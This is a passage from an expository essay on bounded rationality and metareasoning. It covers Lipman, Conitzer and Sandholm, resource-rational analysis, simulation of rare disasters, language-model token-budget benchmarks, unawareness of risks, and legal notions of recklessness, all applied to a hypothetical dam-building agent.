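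Lipman (1991) argues in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that if an agent chooses its actions imperfectly because choosing well takes computation, it is odd to assume that it chooses its method of choosing perfectly. In his example, the agent chooses between $100 and an unknown sum, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent could take the $100, test the number, buy a book of algorithms to find a good test, and so on without end.

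Lipman answers by building a sequence of ever larger sets of options. Each set adds the ways the agent could resolve its uncertainty about the options in the previous set. He shows that the sequence eventually reaches a set that needs no additions, provided it can continue past every finite step into transfinite ones. That set already contains every way of thinking further, so a model in which the agent picks what looks best from it has no hidden assumption that the agent reasons perfectly. Only the economist modelling the agent has to go through the sequence. The result shows that the idea of an optimal amount of thinking is consistent, but it does not provide a way for an agent to find that amount.

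In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that such constructions describe the problem limited agents face. Each added level takes much more effort to think through, and the benefits soon shrink. Thorstad also finds the tradeoff between programs A and B in everyday thinking. Told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Never trusting a quick answer would prevent such mistakes but waste effort whenever the quick answer is right.

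Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) argue in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that replacing "maximise utility" with "maximise utility minus the cost of thinking" creates another problem that demands perfect rationality and is usually harder. They conclude that an agent can never fully take account of its own resources for deliberation. They object to treating metareasoning as a formal solution to the problem of limited rationality, not to agents using it.

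Their alternative is an agent that works on its problem until something interrupts it at a moment it cannot predict, and then acts on its best answer so far. An outside observer could describe the result as a careful balance between quality and effort, although the agent never weighed one against the other. Similarly, if the river agent's decision to start building looks like a calculated risk, it may only reflect when the computing time ran out.

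*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, describes a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, the best plan is instead to spend all six on the third city, for a saving of 4. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case without the time needed growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

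Metareasoning is also harder when the agent is uncertain what its thinking will reveal. In one example, a prospecting robot has time to test only some of its possible digging sites. With 5 units of time, it should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the newspaper problem, even when each site allows only one simple test. In general, it is even harder to choose tests to find out which state the world is in.

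These results concern the worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. The newspaper problem can be solved quickly if each extra hour in a city always helps less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that this pattern often fails, for instance when an algorithm needs time to set up before it produces anything. It also fails with the two control stations, where the first lookup gains nothing and the second gains everything. So the cases where the one-step rule fails are also among those with no easy exact method.

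A faster machine doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. In one simple case that Hay and colleagues solve, the agent compares an action whose success rate it knows with one whose success rate could be anything. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by a thousandth of the value of success, the best policy never runs more than 247 simulations. If the reduction is a millionth, the limit is 249,997. The time their method needs to work out the policy grows roughly with the square of this limit, so a machine that makes the reduction ten times smaller could need a hundred times as many steps to work out exactly when to stop.

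An agent can end the regress of reasoning about how much to reason by capping its planning time, but its estimate of the risk it is accepting is then only as good as the reasoning it did before the cap.

### Hazards with no place in the model

The agent in the worked example knew that there might be a fault. An agent whose model gives the fault zero probability would value acting at once at the full 200 and the perfect check at nothing. It would skip the check whether running it subtracted 60 from the payoff or only 1. If the check subtracted 150, both agents would act without it, but the second could not warn anybody of the risk.

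More computing power does not correct this by itself, because the value-of-computation formula ranks checks using the same model that omits the fault. More generally, Horvitz points out that decision theory's rules of probability and utility specify how an agent should keep its beliefs and preferences consistent, but not which propositions it should represent or in how much detail.

Lipman's approach fills part of the gap. His agents can be unsure what their own information implies, so they can treat "this design fails in a flood" as possible even when the design logically rules it out, or the reverse. They then eliminate inconsistent possibilities by thinking. This works for questions they have asked but not yet answered. For questions they haven't thought to ask, they can reserve some probability for "something else", as in the river table. That gives a broad search some value, but it doesn't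 direct the search towards any particular fault.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Very strong Go programs have been known to overlook things. They plan by simulating possible continuations, and a learned network guides which moves they examine. Griffiths notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo had played the equivalent of several human lifetimes of simulated games by the time it beat one of the world's best players.

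Lee Sedol lost his March 2016 match against AlphaGo by four games to one. In the game he won, his move 78 was an unexpected play in the centre of the board. AlphaGo's network had reportedly given that move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong with its reply. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was still about 70 per cent at that point, and fell sharply only around move 87.

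The figure of 1 in 10,000 estimated how likely a strong player was to choose the move, not how good the move was. AlphaGo's search concentrated on moves that its network rated as likely, so it had probably spent little effort on this one. Rationing computation this way is sensible on average. The program did represent this hazard, since the move was legal and had a probability attached. Hay and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method of guiding search in Go. The method treats each simulation as if it were a real move with real consequences, so it spends too little effort on options that currently look bad, where a surprise would matter most.

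Later work found a flaw that looks more like a gap in the model. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program against KataGo, a freely available program stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it would lose to human amateurs. It usually won by letting KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it. Human experts could learn the method and win with it unaided.

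The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same encirclement.

The attacker won 97 per cent of its games by searching for a position that KataGo misjudges and would rarely meet in ordinary play. Nothing in a river searches for the worst combination of gates, so that win rate is little guide to how often an agent would, by chance, meet a situation it misjudges. But the games show that a program can be far better than any human on average and still misjudge a danger that an amateur could be taught to see.

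## Resource-rational analysis: people and language models measured against their limits

Researchers developed bounded optimality and metareasoning as standards for machines, but the same mathematics can help explain minds that nobody designed. *Resource-rational analysis* is a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best use of limited time and computing power. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) use it to explain the many experiments in which people break the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. An earlier method, John Anderson's rational analysis, predicted behaviour from people's goals and surroundings while assuming as little as possible about the limits of their minds, so it could not explain mistakes that those limits cause.

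### The method

The analysis has five steps:

1. State the problem that some part of the mind solves, and what an ideal solution would look like.
2. Assume an architecture, including the operations the mind can perform, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Derive the strategy that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost on that architecture.
4. Compare the strategy's predictions with what people do.
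5. If they differ, revise the problem or the architecture and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The third step uses this formula:

best heuristic = the heuristic h, among all those the brain can run, with the highest E[u(result)] − E[cost]

A heuristic here is any procedure for making one judgement or decision. The formula's cost term is what could have been gained by spending the same time and attention on later decisions. The formula evaluates a whole procedure in the way that the value of computation evaluates a single step.

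In anchoring, for example, people estimating a number they don't know tend to start from some initial figure and end up too close to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first guess is 64 too low and each adjustment halves the remaining error. Each unit of final error carries a penalty of 1, and the effort of each adjustment carries a penalty of 3. The fourth adjustment reduces the error from 8 to 4, which is worth the effort. The fifth would save only 2, so the best strategy stops at an answer that is still 4 too low. If the penalty per unit of error were 10, the best strategy would make seven adjustments and stop 0.5 too low. On this account, higher stakes should shrink the bias but not remove it. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring results fit people choosing the number of adjustments that best balances speed and accuracy.

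In their view, evolution, childhood development and learning have usually solved the maximisation already, so a person facing a decision applies the resulting rule instead of working it out.

Lieder and Griffiths also account for limited experience. Because nobody can adapt directly to the true environment, a second version of their formula averages over all the environments consistent with a person's information. This matters for disasters because a rule shaped by experience can suit ordinary days very well and still be a poor fit for something that has never happened.

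### What the method has found about people

Some results contradict the usual view that people think hastily. People gather more evidence than the best strategy would in experiments where they earn points for each correct judgement of whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. In a planning task, people's trade-off between decision quality and time spent was about 86 per cent as good as the best possible, although their mental steps matched the best strategy's only about 55 per cent of the time.

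Researchers can also have a computer derive the best strategy, and in one case this revealed a heuristic that nobody had described. In the task, people choose between several bets. They know how likely each outcome is, but have to click to see what a bet pays if that outcome occurs. When the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest, the best strategy is to check only what the bets pay for that outcome, one bet at a time, and take the first that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this strategy on problems of this kind.

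Someone using it never looks at the unlikely outcomes. That does little harm when a bet is worth a few cents, but would be disastrous for someone approving a dam. Lieder and Griffiths also cite an analysis by Icard and Goodman, who found that it is often best to ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables.

### Can the costs be made to fit anything?

In one of the commentaries published with the article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the method does not restrict what can count as a limit. Lieder and Griffiths explain decisions by a shortage of time, memory by a shortage of storage, and reasoning by the number of variables a person can handle. With that much freedom, a theorist could find limits that make almost any behaviour optimal. The critics propose using one limit everywhere, the amount of information a mental channel can carry, which engineers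 already know how to measure.

This complaint is serious, because an explanation that would fit any behaviour explains nothing. One answer is to measure the limits separately. In another commentary, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin point out that researchers can estimate how children's mental resources grow with age instead of assuming it. They found that children of six and seven combine what they have learned with what they see as well as adults do, if the task is simple enough.

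The other main complaint is that the method takes optimality for granted. When people fall short of the predicted strategy, the researcher's fifth step is to look for a missing limit, and the researcher concludes that people are doing badly only as a last resort, if at all. Lieder and Griffiths partly accept this. They allow an analysis to end with a large gap between people and the best strategy, once the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to model the limits. They also expect people's heuristics to be imperfect, since evolution and learning have limits too, and they write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

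Matteo Colombo, a philosopher, accepts resource-rational analysis as a research tool but not as a standard of good reasoning. He asks why anyone ought to meet that standard and what would count as an error under it. Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues doubt that the calculation it requires is possible for many real decisions, such as whom to marry, because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.

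### Why very few simulations can be enough

People seem to make many decisions by imagining how things might turn out. Lieder and Griffiths describe work by Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2014), who calculated how many such simulations an agent should run per decision to earn the most reward over a long series of decisions. The best number is very small, and it is one whenever acting takes at most three times as long as simulating the action.

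Suppose a reward lies behind the left door 70 per cent of the time and behind the right door otherwise. An agent that runs one simulation and follows it goes left 70 per cent of the time and wins 58 per cent of its tries. An agent that runs three simulations and follows the majority wins 61 per cent. If a simulation and an action each take one second, the first agent wins 0.29 times a second and the second wins 0.15 times. Running more simulations is worthwhile only when acting is slow or the stakes are high compared with the value of the time. If the action took 100 seconds, the second agent would win slightly more per second.

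An agent that simulates outcomes as often as they really happen will almost never simulate a rare disaster. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, ten simulations have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. The agent would need about 6,900 simulations for an even chance of including it at least once. A machine that runs a million simulations per decision would simulate this fault about 100 times, but would still have a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault with a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring.

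### Simulating disasters more often than they happen

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) asked which outcomes an agent should simulate if it can't simulate many. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, restate their rule:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − E[u]|

Here p(o) is the true probability of outcome o, u(o) is its utility, E[u] is the average utility over all outcomes, and q(o) is the share of simulations the outcome should get. An outcome gets more simulations if it is likely, or much better or worse than average.

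The hidden-fault plan from the discussion of metareasoning gains 200 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that loses 1,000,000, so its expected utility is 100. Success is 100 above that average and has a probability of 0.9999, and multiplying the two gives 99.99. The fault is 999,900 below the average and has a probability of 0.0001, which also gives 99.99. The agent should therefore run half its simulations on the fault, 5,000 times its true frequency. With only two outcomes, the split is always half and half, however rare the disaster, because the probability-weighted distances above and below an average are equal.

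To correct for simulating the fault so often, the agent multiplies each simulated outcome by p/q, which is 0.0002 for the fault and 1.9998 for success. It then adds the results and divides by the total of these weights. If five of ten simulations show the fault, the estimate is exactly 100.

The table compares this rule with simulating outcomes at their true frequency. In both cases the agent runs ten simulations and acts if its estimate is above zero. In the second row, the fault is ten times more likely, so the agent should drop the plan.

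| Chance of the fault | True value of acting | Better choice | Chooses correctly at true frequencies | Chooses correctly with weighted simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Act | 99.9% | 82.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −800 | Drop the plan | 1.0% | 98.9% |

An agent that follows true frequencies nearly always sees ten successes, so it nearly always acts. It accepts the bad plan 99 per cent of the time, at an average loss of about 792. The weighted rule instead makes the agent drop a good plan about one time in six, at an average loss of about 17.

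Nobandegani and colleagues report that experiments by Lieder and his co-authors confirmed a central prediction, that people overweight extreme outcomes whether they are rare or frequent. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this attention to extreme outcomes may explain why some people fear flying and others play the lottery.

These results have opposite implications for whether an agent with little time would overlook a disaster. Such an agent should run few simulations, which would normally miss the disaster, but a well-designed one would aim them at the outcomes that matter most. It could then simulate the disaster repeatedly, judge it unlikely enough, and go ahead with its plan.

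Like the value of computation, the rule ignores any outcome to which the agent gives zero probability. It also uses the average utility, which is what the agent is trying to estimate. With two known outcomes, the agent could calculate the average directly, without simulations, but in a realistic problem it would need a quick way to tell which outcomes are extreme. People may rely on memory for this, since emotionally striking events are easier to recall, but memory can't supply examples of an unprecedented catastrophe.

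### When there is time for only two simulations

The weighted rule is the best one only if the agent runs many simulations. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance (how widely estimates scatter) plus the square of its bias (how far they lean consistently to one side). With s simulations, the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/s and the squared bias in proportion to 1/s². Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu minimised the variance, which is nearly all of the error when s is large.

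The bias is very large when the agent simulates the hidden-fault plan twice. A quarter of the time, both simulations show the fault. The weights then cancel out because neither simulation shows a success, and the agent estimates the plan's value at −999,800.

Nobandegani and colleagues derive a rule that takes both kinds of error into account. Writing d for the distance |u(o) − E[u]|, it is:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × d × √((1 + d√s) / (d√s))

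When s is large, the square root is close to 1, so the rule agrees with the earlier one. When s is small, the square root is largest for outcomes close to the average, so the agent gives more simulations to ordinary outcomes.

How many more simulations the fault gets depends on the unit of utility. With the figures above and s equal to 2, the fault still gets about 49.9 per cent of the simulations. If a loss of 1,000,000 counts as one unit, the same formula gives the fault only 1.5 per cent. Expected utility theory treats the choice of unit as arbitrary, so without some further fact about the agent to fix the unit, the rule doesn't determine how often an agent with little time should think about disaster.

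Nobandegani and colleagues tested their rule against patterns in people's choices. People tend to gamble on unlikely gains and play safe with likely ones, and the pattern reverses for losses. The new rule reproduced this pattern with only two simulations and a standard utility curve from psychology. The older rule did not in the same simulations, although Lieder and his co-authors had matched the pattern better by adding random noise to the utilities. The new rule also reproduced a similar reversal between small and large sums. Psychologists already knew about these patterns, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be.

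### Human limits that machines lack

Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three limits. People have one lifetime, with well under a million hours of experience to learn from, and one brain with fixed computing power. They also can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they have to communicate through narrow channels such as speech and writing.

AI systems escape all three limits to some extent. The language model GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person over 5,000 years to speak aloud without a break. Developers can add processors and copy what one system has learned directly into another.

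Griffiths therefore expects some human traits not to carry over to machines. A machine with plenty of data doesn't have to learn from a few examples, and one with plenty of computing power doesn't need subgoals. For example, the fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use methods that take around 50 moves and pass through recognisable stages, such as finishing one side. A computer can look up a solution of at most 20 moves in a very large table, without going through such stages. Machines that share their memories directly may not need teaching or language among themselves.

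We therefore can't use the small numbers found in people, such as one simulation or three variables, to predict the numbers for a superhuman agent, but the tradeoff behind them applies to any finite machine. Griffiths adds that machines should resemble people more when both face the same constraint, as in sciences where data is scarce. Rare catastrophes seem to be such a case, since they leave few past examples to learn from.

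### Language models on a shared budget

Experiments on language models avoid one problem with research on people because the experimenter sets the budget and can count every token. Several tests from 2026 give a model one budget for a whole set of problems, so work on one problem leaves less for the rest.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R^3-Bench*, gave six leading models 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with six problems per contest. Each model worked with or without tools, on a budget of either 20 or 80 per cent of the resources it used without a limit. The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times per level, and used the results to work out how the model could best have divided its budget.

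That best division beat the model's own in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, and tied in the other. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working without tools on programming problems with the tighter budget, solved an average of 1.38 problems per contest, but would have solved 3.12 with the best division. On the tighter budget, several models missed problems mainly because they had used the budget on others. With a looser budget, most of the models more often gave up partway through a problem they had solved when given it alone.

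Some of this gap comes from hindsight. No agent could know its own success rates in advance, and choosing the best division from five noisy runs makes that division look better than it would be in practice. Splitting the budget equally also beat the choices of several models (three according to the paper's abstract, four according to its results section) when they worked without tools on the looser budget. But this comparison used hindsight too, because it credited the equal split with successes from the separate runs.

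Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, studied what determines how models divide their effort among questions. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a point value next to each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order. In the longest exams, later questions got much less effort (the correlation between position and effort was −0.48). The correlation between effort and point value was only 0.11, and in the shortest exams it was zero.

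When told to plan their budget, the models spread their effort over more questions but did not shift it towards the valuable ones. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two strongest models mostly kept to the printed order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

That insensitivity to value is directly relevant to accepted risk, because an agent should check more carefully when more is at stake. These models barely changed their effort when a question was worth fifteen points instead of one. But an exam mark is a weak signal of stakes, and the models might respond more strongly to a warning that people could die.

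In another test, *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026), models had to commit to a plan before solving any problems. The test covered 20 models in 30 configurations, some with extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. Each model was given up to about 30 problems and half the tokens it had needed to attempt them all. It had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to use on each. A plan scores 0 if it is no better than a random order, and 1 if it is as good as one made with perfect knowledge of the model's own abilities.

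The average score was 0.10 when the token allocations were only advisory, and −0.60 when they were binding. The comparison behind the negative score is somewhat unfair to the models, because the random order they were compared with did not have to keep to any allocations. But the models were bad at judging how many tokens they would need. When the researchers kept a model's choice of problems but replaced its allocations with equal shares, they recovered 57 per cent of the difference between the two scores.

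*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from puzzles solved one at a time. Each puzzle has between 3 and 16 variables, two of which determine the outcome through a hidden rule, and the model has to identify those two from a list of trials. It can test every pair in turn, or use each trial to eliminate pairs. The four models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. The shift was smaller for rules where a single trial eliminates few pairs, and on those the Qwen models barely shifted at all.

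Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that resource rationality emerges without any training reward for saving computation, but their experiment cannot show that. The models had no budget to ration, and the researchers did not compare them with the best possible strategy. The models could also have learned from human writing which method suits a large puzzle. Hu and colleagues note that longer reasoning might reflect difficulty keeping track of intermediate results rather than deliberate use of resources. The finding is still compatible with the others, because a model can choose a sensible method for a given problem and be bad at deciding which problem deserves the effort.

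### Does rationing improve with capability?

So far there is little sign that it does so reliably. Wang and colleagues compared the models' gaps with their scores on an index combining more than fifty benchmarks. Pairs of models within 3 points of each other on the index differed in their gaps by 9.6 to 21.0 percentage points on average, about as much as pairs more than 4 points apart, which differed by 12.0 to 19.2. In mathematics without tools on the tighter budget, the model with the highest index score wasted the largest share of what it could have achieved. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta likewise found that higher accuracy did not consistently bring better planning.

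There are some exceptions. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested ten models with and without extended reasoning. On average, the models left 47 per cent of unanswerable questions out of their plans with extended reasoning, compared with 26 per cent without it. In Fan and colleagues' exams, larger Qwen models attempted more of the questions than smaller ones and followed the printed order less strictly. But the DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest in that study, attempted a smaller share of the questions on the longest exams than any Qwen model did.

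These results don't rule out better rationing. The comparison with the capability index covers only a few models of similar strength, and the newest models in these tests date from the spring of 2026. Fan and colleagues also mention that other researchers have begun training models to solve or skip problems under a shared budget. Poor rationing may therefore reflect what developers have trained for so far.

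A more basic limitation is that none of the four tests involves a rare catastrophic outcome. A wrong answer or an unattempted problem earns nothing, and no mistake can cancel the points earned on other problems. A model that never considered unlikely disasters would lose no marks. Adding a large penalty at its natural frequency would not fix this, because most tests would end before a disaster occurred, as with program A. Researchers would have to plant the hazards and then measure how much of its budget a model spent looking for them.

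## What it means to accept an overlooked risk knowingly

An agent can knowingly accept the risk of a hazard it has overlooked, because it can know that its plan may contain a fault without knowing of any particular fault. If about 1 in 100,000 of the similar plans it checked this thoroughly later failed, it has good reason to give the next one a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, even though it can't point to anything wrong with that plan.

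The preface paradox, which Makinson described in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), is a similar case. An author believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true, yet Makinson considered the author rational.

Replacing beliefs with probabilities resolves much of the puzzle. Suppose the book makes 1,000 statements, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being true. The author should be confident of every one, but the chance that they are all true is only about 37 per cent. Similarly, the river agent's plan might depend on 10,000 conclusions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a hidden fatal flaw. The chance of at least one such flaw is then about 1 in 100,000.

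Unlike the author, the river agent doesn't expect to find a mistake in this particular plan. But if it approves a million such plans, it should expect about ten to fail, although it judged each safe enough to build.

### Named, estimated and unimagined risks

An agent accepts a *named risk* when it has identified the hazard, as when it knows that ice could jam a certain relay but decides that a heater isn't worth the money. It accepts an *estimated residual risk* when it has a figure for the hazards it may have missed, such as the 1 in 100,000 above. Under *unawareness*, the agent's reasoning leaves the possibility out altogether, so the agent runs the risk without having accepted it.

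Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in its current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Their definition of unawareness therefore includes absent-mindedness as well as a lack of the necessary concepts. In one of their examples, a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it will eat native plants. She could have thought of that, whereas early industrialists could not have taken the greenhouse effect into account, because nobody had yet worked out the science. More computing power would presumably help with the conservationist's kind of oversight, but less with the industrialists'.

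Economists have modelled both people who are unaware of some possibilities and people who suspect that they are. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models people who revise their beliefs when they discover new outcomes. At each stage, these people act as though they know every possible outcome, so they never expect to discover another.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome called "none of the above". Suppose, for example, that two drugs treat the same condition. If each drug either works or fails, there are four combinations of results. If each might instead have a third result, a long-term side effect that nobody can yet describe, there are nine combinations, and five of them include an undescribed effect. A patient can assign those five combinations a probability and the undescribed effect a utility, which reflects how much the patient fears or welcomes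 the unknown.

A discovery can raise this leftover probability as well as lower it. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to explore, but finding the structure of DNA suggested that there was more to learn than people had thought. If the river agent finds a flaw of a kind it had never considered, it may likewise have reason to raise its estimate of how many flaws remain.

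Steele and Stefánsson apply this kind of reasoning to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scheme gains 100 units of utility under every contingency a policy-maker can list. She also thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of something she hasn't listed, in which case she expects the scheme to lose 10,000. The scheme's expected utility is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 10,000, or −102, so she should reject it even though it does well in every case she can describe.

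It is hard to say where the 2 per cent should come from. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a category containing *all* the other ways the world might be. They think a person can still suspect that a list is incomplete, particularly if the situation is new or complex, or resembles others that brought surprises. That seems right, but such a suspicion doesn't give a precise figure for an unprecedented scheme. The river agent's figure of 1 in 100,000 is reliable only if its earlier plans were similar enough to this one.

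Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a related problem in which an early artificial general intelligence might commit to a policy before thinking of a possibility that would have changed its choice. The essay proposes that the agent should revise its starting probabilities when it becomes aware of something new, and then reconsider. This would help the river agent before construction, but less once the dams were holding back water.

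### Who knows about the risk

Either the agent or someone else might know about a risk. If the agent follows a fixed three-week limit on checking, perhaps only the designer who set the limit has estimated the danger. If training favoured a program that checks very little, possibly nobody has estimated it.

Criminal law also distinguishes people by what they were aware of. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for US states, has these definitions:

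- A person causes a result *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- A person acts *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in their situation.
- A person acts *negligently* if they should be aware of such a risk but aren't, and their failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take.

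By these definitions, the river agent would not *knowingly* destroy the dams, because it thinks their collapse very unlikely. It knowingly takes a risk, which is at most reckless. The law applies these terms to people and not to programs, but they help to separate the cases:

| Case | Who is aware of the risk | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows that ice may jam a relay, and builds anyway | The agent | The agent is reckless if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it is a gross deviation |
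| The agent estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that it has missed a fatal flaw, and builds | The agent, without knowing what the flaw is | The same as for the relay |
| The designer estimates the risk and sets a three-week limit on checking | The designer | The designer may be reckless, but the agent is not |
| Training favoured a program that checks little, and nobody estimated the risk | Nobody | The developer may be negligent |
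| Nobody could reasonably have thought of the hazard | Nobody | Neither reckless nor negligent |

The second case is the least obvious, because the agent can't say what it is disregarding. But the Code's definition concerns the risk that harm will result from the conduct, and doesn't specify how. An agent that knows its plan has some chance of drowning people is aware of that risk, even if it doesn't know which part of the plan would fail.

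Whether a 1 in 100,000 chance is "substantial" is less clear. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a skier who had killed another skier in a collision, the Colorado Supreme Court held that the risk of an unlikely harm can still be substantial if the harm is serious enough. A small chance of destroying a river valley could therefore qualify.

The risk must also be unjustifiable. Surgeons knowingly accept some chance that a patient will die, but they aren't reckless if the operation is worth that risk. The river agent has a similar defence if its trillion-dollar figure covers the losses of everyone downstream. If the figure covers only the owner's losses, the agent could follow the same stopping rule and still take a risk that nobody could justify to the people downstream.

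In the training case, a developer who never considered rare disasters may be negligent, while one who realised that training was too short to reveal them and released the program anyway may be reckless. Anthropic uses "reckless" more loosely when it describes its own models' behaviour, as a later section explains.

### Stopping a search without ignoring the risk

An agent that stops checking at some level of risk still counts the remaining risk in its decisions. When the river agent stops at 1 in 100,000, it counts an expected loss of $10 million from flaws it may have missed. If someone offered it a $2 million warning system that would halve the damage from a collapse, it should accept, because the system would save an expected $5 million. An agent that had rounded the risk down to zero would refuse, and it would have no reason to resume checking if checking became cheaper.

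The main argument for rounding very small probabilities to zero is that far-fetched possibilities could otherwise determine every decision. Suppose a stranger warns the river agent that the dams will somehow cause a loss of 10^30 dollars. If the agent assigns this a probability of 1 in 10^20, the expected loss is $10 billion, which could be enough to cancel a very good scheme. At 1 in 10^25, the expected loss is only $100,000. The decision depends on which probability is right, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

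The main argument against rounding small probabilities down to zero is that small risks add up. Suppose an agent ignores every probability below 1 in a million and approves 10 million projects that each have a 1 in 2 million chance of ending in catastrophe. It treats each project as safe, but about five of them will end in catastrophe. Whether the agent ignores a risk also depends on how it describes that risk. A 1 in 50,000 chance of collapse is above the threshold, but if the agent divides it into 100 equally likely kinds of collapse, each has a 1 in 5 million chance and the agent ignores them all.

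A defender of rounding could apply the threshold to the agent's total risk rather than to each project or each kind of failure. Someone would then have to decide which projects to include in the total, and for an agent with many projects the total could easily exceed the threshold.

Some proposed thresholds are also surprisingly high. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, which he took to be roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. By that rule, the river agent would ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a trillion dollars.

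So rounding seems a poor rule for engineering risks, where the probabilities are small but people have some basis for estimating them. Pascal's mugging is a real difficulty, but an agent could also avoid it by capping how bad it rates any outcome, without having to ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dam collapse.

### Agents that choose to be unprepared

In *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), the economists Maćkowiak and Wiederholt propose that crises occur when something rare happens to "consciously unprepared agents", who then respond badly. They developed the model in working papers starting with *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011).

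In the model, tomorrow will bring either normal times (n) or a rare event (r), and the agent knows the probability of each. It must choose an action for each case today, because there won't be time to plan once the event has begun. The best action in each case is a number that the agent could calculate from available information if it had unlimited capacity to think. A wrong choice causes a loss equal to the square of the error multiplied by a factor δ, which represents how harmful errors are in that case.

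The agent has a fixed amount of thinking, κ, to divide between the two cases. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt measure it in bits, by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty. If the agent spends κ_r bits on the rare event, its expected loss when that event happens is:

L_r = δ_r × Σ_r × 2^(−2κ_r)

Here Σ_r is the agent's uncertainty about the best action before it starts thinking, measured as a variance. Each bit divides the expected loss by four. The formula for normal times is the same, with n in place of r. The agent divides its thinking to minimise p_r × L_r + p_n × L_n, where p_r and p_n are the probabilities of the two cases.

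Because a bit removes the same proportion of the loss in either case, a little more thinking does the most good wherever the probability-weighted loss is larger. The agent therefore keeps moving its effort towards that case until the two are equal:

p_r × L_r = p_n × L_n

If the rare event has a probability of 1 per cent, then L_r / L_n = 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The agent should expect to lose 99 times as much from acting badly during the rare event as in normal times.

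An agent may not avoid such a lopsided result even if mistakes in the rare event are more harmful. The table compares two agents, each with about 3.33 bits of thinking to divide and a starting variance of 1 in both cases. The first row uses figures from one of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's examples.

| Cost of a mistake in the rare event | Share of thinking spent on the rare event | Expected loss in normal times | Expected loss in the rare event |
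|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in normal times | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 times as high | 50% | 0.1 | 9.9 |

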